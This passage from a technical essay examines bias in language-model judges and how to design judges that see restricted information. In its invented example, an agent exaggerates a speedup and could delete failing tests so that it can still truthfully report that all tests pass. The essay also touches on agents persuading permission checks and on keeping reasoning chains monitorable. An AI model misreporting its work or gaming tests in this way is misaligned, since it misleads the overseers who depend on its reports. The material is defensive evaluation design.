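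Tapwal and colleagues summarise such shifts with a measure of anchoring. Let F be the rise, compared with Blind, in the share of verdicts for the summary that the label favours. O is the rise for the other summary and T is the rise in ties, and any fall counts as zero. Then

anchoring = F / (F + O + T).

This score shows the direction of the shift but not its size. Under Truth, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's baseline verdicts for summary 1 rose from 46 to 75 percent and no other verdict's share increased, so its anchoring is 1.00. With PBP, the share rose by 1.0 point for summary 1 and 0.3 points for summary 2, so its anchoring is 1.0/1.3, or 0.77. The two scores look similar, although the baseline shift toward summary 1 is 29 times as large.

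The Flip results cast doubt on the idea that judges favour whichever summary is labelled as a language model's. If they did, swapping the labels should have moved verdicts to summary 2, but all five baseline judges still chose summary 1 at least 75 percent of the time. The paper calls this negligible anchoring in one passage and strong anchoring in another. Any label may push these judges towards summary 1, or the labels may have been swapped incorrectly, since one passage describes them as fixed. The paper's breakdown of the shifts can't show which explanation is right because it conflicts with the counts. For example, it reports that 27 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's baseline verdicts moved to ties under Placebo, but the counts contain no ties.

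Reveal-After produced the largest difference between procedures. After the reveal, baseline judges changed 76 to 85 percent of their verdicts, judges using structured reasoning changed 76 to 82 percent, and judges using PBP changed 5 to 22 percent. Tapwal and colleagues attribute the high rates to the labels. However, under Flip the baseline versions of Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B had chosen summary 1 every time, so all their revisions moved away from it, just after they were told it was the language model's. They may have changed their answers only because they were asked again. A control that repeated the question without revealing anything would have tested this.

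The paper reports no confidence intervals, and the judges are much weaker than current models. The difference between PBP and the other procedures is too large to be noise, but its explanation is less certain.

### Shifts in the stated reasons

A judge could keep its verdict and still change its reasons to suit a label. To look for this, Tapwal and colleagues took the pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict under Blind and under Flip, and compared the two explanations. They converted each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated

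drift = (1 − cos) / 2,

where cos is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Drift is therefore 0 for identical explanations and 1 for opposite ones.

Tapwal and colleagues report drift between 0.75 and 0.81 for every judge and take this as evidence of substantial rewriting. Under their formula, a drift of 0.75 requires a cosine similarity of −0.5. That is implausible for two short explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries, because the explanations should share most of their vocabulary. Drift never exceeds 0.28 in the paper's other experiments, so the higher figures may contain an error or use another scale.

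A second measure records whether an explanation is closer in meaning to a description of the favoured label or to a description of the other label. Mistral-7B had the highest score, at about 0.43, and three judges scored 0.10 or less. At 0.5, explanations would be equally likely to be closer to either description, so even Mistral-7B's did not lean towards the favoured label. Without the same measurement under Blind, the scores can't show whether labels changed the reasons.

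### Stability through ties

PBP's verdicts were stable mainly because most of them were ties, and a judge that always declared a tie would be perfectly stable. Ties were usually the right answer here, though. Of 100 pairs that two people compared, one person called 94 ties and the other 92, close to PBP's tie rate of 89 percent.

To be useful, PBP also has to let judges identify the better summary when there is one. The only results for pairs with a clear difference in quality are from the pairs with extracted summaries, and the procedure used to judge those is not reported. The results contain no ties, which suggests that the judges used the baseline procedure. It is therefore unknown whether PBP reduces the influence of labels or just makes judges less willing to pick a winner.

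### When the first assessment becomes an anchor

A judge that has written down an assessment may stick to it even when new information should change it. PBP's low revision rate could reflect such anchoring. The study can't distinguish anchoring from resistance to bias, because the revealed labels were never a good reason to change a verdict. A better test would reveal information that should affect the verdict, for instance that a figure in one summary does not appear in the source.

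A developer can measure anchoring by adding a separate run in which a fresh judge receives everything at once. Let J be that judge's verdict, J₁ the staged judge's verdict on the primary evidence, and J₂ the staged judge's verdict after it sees the later information. J₂ − J₁ is how much the staged judge revised its verdict. J₂ − J is the effect of staging, which includes any anchoring on the first assessment. If fresh judges usually reject an output after seeing a failed test, but staged judges continue to accept it, the staged judges are probably anchored on their first assessment.

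Making the judge commit to its own answer first can also help. Zhou's judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to write its own solution before comparing it with the generator's. However, a judge with a wrong solution will reject a correct answer.

LSU's limits on revision involve the same trade-off. A rule that allows additions but no deletions preserves mistaken notes along with correct ones. Limits based on confidence are more flexible, but they help only if the judge is usually more confident when it is right. PBP avoids part of the problem by asking for notes before any verdict, so an early verdict can't bias them. A developer could go further and give the notes to a fresh judge for scoring.

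### When the cue is already visible

Locking the notes does not protect them from a cue that the judge saw while writing them. The printed PBP prompt shows the labels beside the summaries from the start. In the tidal power example, a judge that reads "older program" next to summary 2 might look for clumsy transitions, quote a real one and later give a low score for fluency. The score would follow from the locked notes, and an auditor reading them would find a genuine quotation and no mention of the label.

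PBP's steady results suggest that this seldom happened in the experiment. However, a biased judge has few flaws to select from when it compares two paraphrases of equal quality, and it would have more with longer or more uneven outputs.

The remedy is to leave the labels out of the prompt until the program has saved the judge's notes, as LSU requires for the suspect's print. If a label is irrelevant, as an author's name usually is, there is no reason to reveal it at all.

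Some cues cannot be withheld until later because they are part of the evidence. Dror and colleagues give the example of a handwriting sample, which an examiner can hardly study without also reading what it says. Length and tone pose the same problem for an automated judge. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text, 4 to 11 percent of verdicts shifted in its favour under the baseline method, and 9 to 14 percent did under structured reasoning. Making the tone more assertive had almost the same effect. Under PBP, neither change shifted more than 2 percent of verdicts, though this may again be because PBP produces many ties.

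## How to build and test a judge with restricted information

A developer first defines what the verdict should measure, then lists everything the judge receives and classifies each item as evidence, a cue or both. The developer then chooses how to treat each item and tests those choices on outputs with known correct verdicts. In an invented example, an agent has rewritten part of a data-processing script to make it faster, and a judge has to accept or reject the change.

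### Deciding what the judge sees

The judge should accept the change if the script runs at least 10 percent faster, still gives correct results on any valid input, and follows the project's written conventions. These criteria are more useful than asking whether this is "a good change", because a judge asked that question could reasonably consider speed, readability or how much work the agent did. A program can measure the speed, so the judge only has to assess the other two requirements. People who applied the criteria independently would mostly agree, so the developer can assemble a test set with known verdicts.

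A precise definition can prevent more errors than restricting what the judge sees. Claude Mythos Preview gave far fewer wrong labels when Lynch and colleagues spelled out what "non-compliant" meant than when they only hid the consequence, but with the definition it often refused to answer.

The list of inputs should come from the exact text that reaches the judge, because small parts of a prompt are easy to overlook. Li and colleagues began their study after adding one example of a 4-point answer to a grading prompt and seeing the scores of unrelated answers shift. They later found that replacing the scores 1 to 5 with the letters E to A changed 18 to 20 percent of GPT-4o's scores. The list should also include filenames, the order of the responses and any folder the judge can open.

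A developer can test whether an item is a cue by imagining that it changes while the script stays the same. If the correct verdict would also stay the same, the item is a cue and should not affect the judge's verdict. An item is evidence if a careful reviewer would make more mistakes without it. The agent's summary is both, because rewording it does not change the script, but it may point to a special case that a reviewer would otherwise miss.

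| Input | Classification | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Task and rubric | Evidence | Keep, with identical wording for every output |
| Changed code | Both, because its comments can argue for it | Keep the code and delay the comments |
| Run time and test results, measured by the developer | Evidence | Keep |
| Trace | Both, because it can contain the agent's remarks | Keep the commands and mask the remarks |
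| Agent's summary | Both | Replace with the results of checking its claims |
| Agent's name | Mostly a cue | Remove |
| An earlier reviewer's verdict | Both | Remove, or delay until the judge has recorded its own |
| What happens if the judge accepts | Cue | Remove, and put the required standard in the rubric |

Masking an item hides part of it. Replacing an item swaps it for something more trustworthy, such as a reference solution instead of the agent's argument. Delaying an item, also called staged disclosure, means showing it to the judge at a later stage.

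Showing a judge an earlier verdict needs particular care. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that judges which gather their own evidence before deciding still deferred to a false earlier verdict, and that even a hedged remark with no authority behind it flipped about 10 percent of correct verdicts.

The developer should also record the reason for each restriction, since two companies withhold similar material for different reasons. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the permission check in Anthropic's coding agent does not read the agent's own prose, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 call for withholding reasoning chains from automated graders during reinforcement learning, so that the chains remain useful for monitoring.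 Testing the judge's accuracy is relevant to Anthropic's reason but would not settle OpenAI's, which would still apply if reading the chains made the graders more accurate.

### Using an explanation without trusting it

Suppose the agent writes in its summary that it profiled the script before changing anything, that storing parsed dates made the script 30 percent faster, that all 212 tests pass, and that this is the cleanest possible solution. The developer can use the factual parts of the summary without showing the summary to the judge.

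A separate model, which gives no verdict, lists the factual claims and drops the rest, including the praise for the solution. A program then checks each claim against the trace or a measured outcome, and the judge sees only the results of these checks.

| Claim | Check | Result | What the judge receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent profiled the script first | Look in the trace for a profiling command before the first edit | Confirmed | Nothing, because the definition doesn't require it |
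| The script is 30 percent faster | Time both versions on the same machine | False | "Run time fell by 12 percent" |
| All 212 tests pass | Run the tests | Confirmed | "212 of 212 tests pass" |

The judge does not need to know that the agent claimed 30 percent, because the measured improvement meets the requirement and the exaggeration is not evidence about the code. If the judge were grading whether the agent reports its work honestly, it would have to see the false claim, which would be the main evidence.

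Checking the agent's claims can't reveal what it left out. If the project had 218 tests before the change and the agent deleted six that failed, the claim that all 212 tests pass would still be true. The developer therefore also needs a fixed list of checks to run on every output, whatever the agent claims. The list should include comparing the test files before and after the change.

The results can also bias the judge. An agent that makes twenty trivial but true claims would look more careful than one that makes three, so the judge should receive only the results that are relevant to the definition, in a standard format. A person can check important claims that the program can't. The model that extracts the claims may miss or distort some, and the developer can estimate how often by comparing its output with claims that people extract from a sample of the explanations.

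Parts of this method have precedents. A monitor in Anthropic's August study compared each agent's paper with its code, and the judge in *ResearchFlow-Eval* decided whether the evidence met each criterion, regardless of what the system reported. Neither study compared its method with a judge that simply read the explanation, so a developer has to test claim checking like any other restriction.

### Judging the same outputs with and without the material

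The basic test is to run the judge on the same outputs with and without the material in question. To allow for verdicts that change by chance, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent every original prompt twice. If C is the share of verdicts that stay the same on repetition and R is the share that stay the same when a cue is added, then

excess = C − R.

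For example, if 91 percent of verdicts stay the same when the test is repeated and 85 percent stay the same when an author's name is added, the name accounts for a change of 6 percentage points. This difference can slightly understate a cue's effect, because a random change sometimes reverses a change that the cue caused.

Lukassen and colleagues used this measure to compare seven language-model judges with eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. Most of the decision models hardly ever change a verdict when the same judgment is repeated. The median decision model looked more robust than the median language model from 2026 in eight of eleven tests by the raw share of changed verdicts, but in only three by the excess.

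Lukassen and colleagues count an effect as a bias only if the 95 percent interval for the excess lies entirely above 5 points. Any such margin is a judgement call, so a developer should choose it before seeing the results.

A cue can make a judge more or less accurate depending on which output carries it. When Lukassen and colleagues added invented citations to the worse of two answers, the median decision model's accuracy rose from 66 to 81 percent, but it fell to 41 percent when they added them to the better answer. The models had mostly become less likely to choose whichever answer had the citation. A test that put citations only on worse answers would have made this bias look like good judgement, so the developer should test each cue on both better and worse outputs.

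### Swapped labels and placebos

A developer can test any label with the swapped and placebo conditions that Tapwal and colleagues used. Leaving out the placebo can change the conclusion. In one test, Lukassen and colleagues added a sentence that gave one of the assistants an identity, such as "refugee" or "female". The sentence changed a median of 3 percent of the decision models' verdicts beyond chance, while a neutral note identifying the assistant as a software engineer changed 4 percent. Without that comparison, one might have attributed the effect to prejudice against the named groups, even though the neutral note had about the same effect.

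### Trying to guess what was hidden

Hiding a fact from the judge doesn't work if the judge can infer it from what it still sees. To test for this, the developer gives a second model exactly the material that the judge will see and asks it to guess the hidden fact. Suppose the hidden fact is which of four generators wrote each output, and each generator wrote 50 of the 200 outputs. Random guesses would be right about 25 percent of the time, so a model that names the right generator for 90 outputs, or 45 percent, has found clues to the hidden fact. If one generator wrote most of the outputs, the baseline is higher than 25 percent, because always naming that generator would be right most of the time.

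The guessers should include the judge's own model, which may recognise its own style, and a simple classifier trained on labelled examples. Chae and colleagues' classifier traced half of the sets to the right model even though the sets contained no prose written by the models. The developer can also ask the second model to guess other hidden facts, such as what the verdict will be used for or whether the generator claimed success.

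A correct guess shows that the hidden information is still available to the judge, but the judge may not use it. Bias is also possible after a failed guess. Mahbub and Feng found that self-preference can return after masking when the answer contains mistakes the judge would also make. The developer therefore still has to measure how often the judge is wrong.

### Which verdicts changed

In this invented example, a developer runs two versions of a judge on 100 correct and 100 wrong outputs. The restricted judge accepts 85 of the correct outputs and 30 of the wrong ones. The full-information judge accepts 92 of the correct outputs and 48 of the wrong ones. The table shows where the two judges agree.

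| | Both accept | Only the full-information judge accepts | Only the restricted judge accepts | Both reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 correct outputs | 82 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| 100 wrong outputs | 26 | 22 | 4 | 48 |

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the outputs on which the two judges disagree. If the hidden material had no effect, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way. If b and c are the numbers of disagreements in each direction, the p-value is the probability that b + c fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as b to c.

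For the wrong outputs, the split is 22 to 4 and the p-value is about 0.0005. For the correct outputs, it is 10 to 3 and the p-value is about 0.09. The developer has strong evidence that restriction prevents false acceptances and weaker evidence that it causes false rejections. Random flips make a real effect harder to detect, but they don't bias the test because on average they go in both directions equally often.

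The developer should test the verdicts on correct and wrong outputs separately. Restricting the judge's information corrected 25 verdicts (22 on wrong outputs and 3 on correct ones) and made 14 others wrong. A single test on those totals gives a p-value of about 0.11, which would suggest that the restricted and unrestricted judges might be equally good and would hide the large drop in false acceptances.

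McNemar's test also assumes that the outputs are independent, and ten versions of one answer are not. Lukassen and colleagues had up to twelve versions of an item in a single test, so they used a permutation test instead. They randomly reassigned which of each item's verdicts counted as the plain repetition and recalculated the excess. They did this 10,000 times to see how often chance alone produced an excess as large as the one they had observed.

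If a developer tries many restrictions and keeps the one that scores best, part of that score will be luck, as it was when the agents submitted hundreds of methods to one test set. It helps to choose the restriction using half of the outputs and then check that it works on the other half.

### What the mistakes cost

In the invented example, restriction prevents 18 false acceptances and causes 7 extra false rejections. With c_A and c_R again standing for the harm from a false acceptance and a false rejection, restriction is better when

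18c_A > 7c_R, or c_R < 2.6c_A.

Restriction is therefore the better choice unless a false rejection is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a false acceptance. That threshold is uncertain because the test set is small. The 95 percent interval for the number of extra false rejections is roughly 0 to 14, and at 14 the threshold would fall to about 1.3.

The result also depends on how many outputs are correct in actual use. Let π be that share. Restriction lowers the false acceptance rate by 18 points and raises the false rejection rate by 7, so it is better when

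(1 − π) × 0.18 × c_A > π × 0.07 × c_R.

Suppose 94 percent of outputs are correct, as in Tu and colleagues' GSM8K sample. Among 1,000 outputs, restriction prevents about 11 false acceptances (60 × 0.18) and causes about 66 extra false rejections (940 × 0.07). The judges are the same as before, but far fewer outputs are wrong, so restriction is now worthwhile only if a false acceptance does at least about 6 times as much harm as a false rejection.

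For the script, a false acceptance might put a faulty program into daily use, while a false rejection wastes a few hours of the agent's work. Restriction could therefore easily pass the test even at 94 percent. It would probably fail if the developer were grading easy exercises to give feedback to a model, because both mistakes do about equal harm in that case.

The calculation assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in use as on the test set. They may differ if the developer created the test set's wrong outputs by planting obvious bugs and real agents make subtler ones.

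### Sending disagreements to a person

A developer can also run both judges, accept their verdict when they agree, and send the outputs they disagree on to a person. In the invented example, that is 39 of the 200 outputs. If the person always decides correctly, the remaining errors are the 26 wrong outputs that both judges accept and the 5 correct ones that both reject.

Compared with the restricted judge alone, this removes 10 of the 15 false rejections but only 4 of the 30 false acceptances. The other judge also accepts most of the wrong outputs that the restricted judge wrongly accepts, so no person reviews them. To find out how common these errors are, the developer also needs to review a random sample of the outputs on which the judges agree.

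The 39 reviews prevent 14 errors. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the reviews are worthwhile when the burden of each review is less than about 36 percent of the harm from an error, not counting the burden of running the judge a second time. If 94 percent of outputs are correct, the same disagreement rates produce about 138 reviews per 1,000 outputs, which prevent about 94 false rejections but only two or three false acceptances.

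A developer who mainly fears false acceptances could have a person review only the disagreements in which the restricted judge accepts the output, and let its rejections stand. There are 7 such disagreements among the 200 outputs, and the restricted judge is wrong on 4 of them. Reviewing the other 32 disagreements would only recover 10 correct outputs that the restricted judge rejected.

An explanation that misleads the full-information judge can also mislead the human reviewer. The reviewer should therefore examine the restricted material and record a decision before reading the rest.

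A cheaper option is to send on only the verdicts the judge is unsure of. Decision models suit this because they return probabilities, and at the median they cost 37 times less than the 2026 language models that Lukassen and colleagues tested. In most of the tests, adding a cue flipped 30 percent of the verdicts that the decision models gave with a probability below 0.6, and 3 percent of those above 0.9. But an emotional tone, or a citation on the better answer, flipped even confident verdicts, which filtering by confidence would miss.

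### Do judges that reason first resist cues?

A developer could hide less from a judge if reasoning before the verdict kept cues from biasing it. Cai and colleagues found that reasoning first left most of the effect of explanations in place. Results for other cues are more mixed.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report the most favourable results for reasoning in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. They ran small Qwen3 models with and without reasoning and added cues such as a claimed majority opinion, a well-known author or extra length. With the 4-billion-parameter model, an average of 91 percent of verdicts stayed the same when a cue was added if the model reasoned, compared with 85 percent if it didn't. Padding the worse response had the largest effect in both modes, with 83 percent of verdicts unchanged with reasoning and 74 percent without. Reasoning used only 1.5 to 2.5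 times as much computation.

Jayarao and colleagues did not subtract the verdicts that change on repetition, so some of the gap may be noise. Reasoning also didn't help everywhere. It made verdicts on the hardest chat questions slightly less stable when the cue was the author's identity. On safety questions without any cue, a detailed rubric raised accuracy to 95 percent, compared with 88 percent for reasoning.

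Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, came to the less favourable conclusion that reasoning models are no more robust than others on questions of human preference, though they found reasoning models sturdier on factual questions. When they told judges that most people preferred the wrong answer, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell from 73 to 37 percent on one set of human preferences.

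In their own results on the four preference sets, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before judging, lost 20.5 points on average, while DeepSeek-V3, which does not, lost 32.5. However, GPT-4o also judged without reasoning first and lost only 7, so differences between models matter at least as much. When Wang and colleagues attached false authority to wrong answers on factual questions, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to reason lost about 20 points, compared with 14 for the ordinary version.

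Reasoning can also make a judge susceptible to text that imitates careful thought. Inserting a phrase such as "wait, let me think about it" between two answers made the reasoning judges more likely to choose the later one.

Newer judges are better in some respects. Lukassen and colleagues tested five language models from 2026 and two from 2024, all of which wrote a short explanation before each verdict. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 percent of any 2026 model's verdicts beyond chance, compared with 21 and 37 percent for the 2024 models. Averaged over all the tests, however, the median 2026 model reacted wrongly to 9.7 of every 100 altered prompts beyond chance, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o, from 2024.

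One comparison in that study suggests that writing an explanation before deciding may help a judge resist a claimed majority. Such a claim changed 6 percent of Qwen3.8-27B's verdicts beyond chance, but 26 and 27 percent of the verdicts from two decision models built on it, which return a probability without writing anything. The decision models also had further training and a different request format, so the missing explanation may not be the cause of the difference.

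*Grounded but Not Immune* reports that the strongest judges it tested fail by deferring to a false earlier verdict, even though they put in more effort when they see one. The judges in the paper could look up evidence themselves, which most judges can't do.

Developers can also warn the judge about a specific bias or have it review its own verdict for bias, as *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) proposes. Wang and colleagues found that similar warnings reduced bias by up to 19 percent on preferences and 14 percent on factual questions, while self-review reduced it by up to 10 percent on preferences and 16 percent on factual questions. A warning has to name the right cue, though, and *Grounded but Not Immune* cautions that its own remedies would probably work less well for a developer who didn't know which cue to expect.

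A judge can remain biased by a cue even when it is told to ignore that cue. Lukassen and colleagues told the judge in every prompt to ignore the order of the answers, but all eight decision models still had a position bias. Running each comparison in both orders and averaging the two probabilities removes that bias entirely, but it takes twice as many judge calls.
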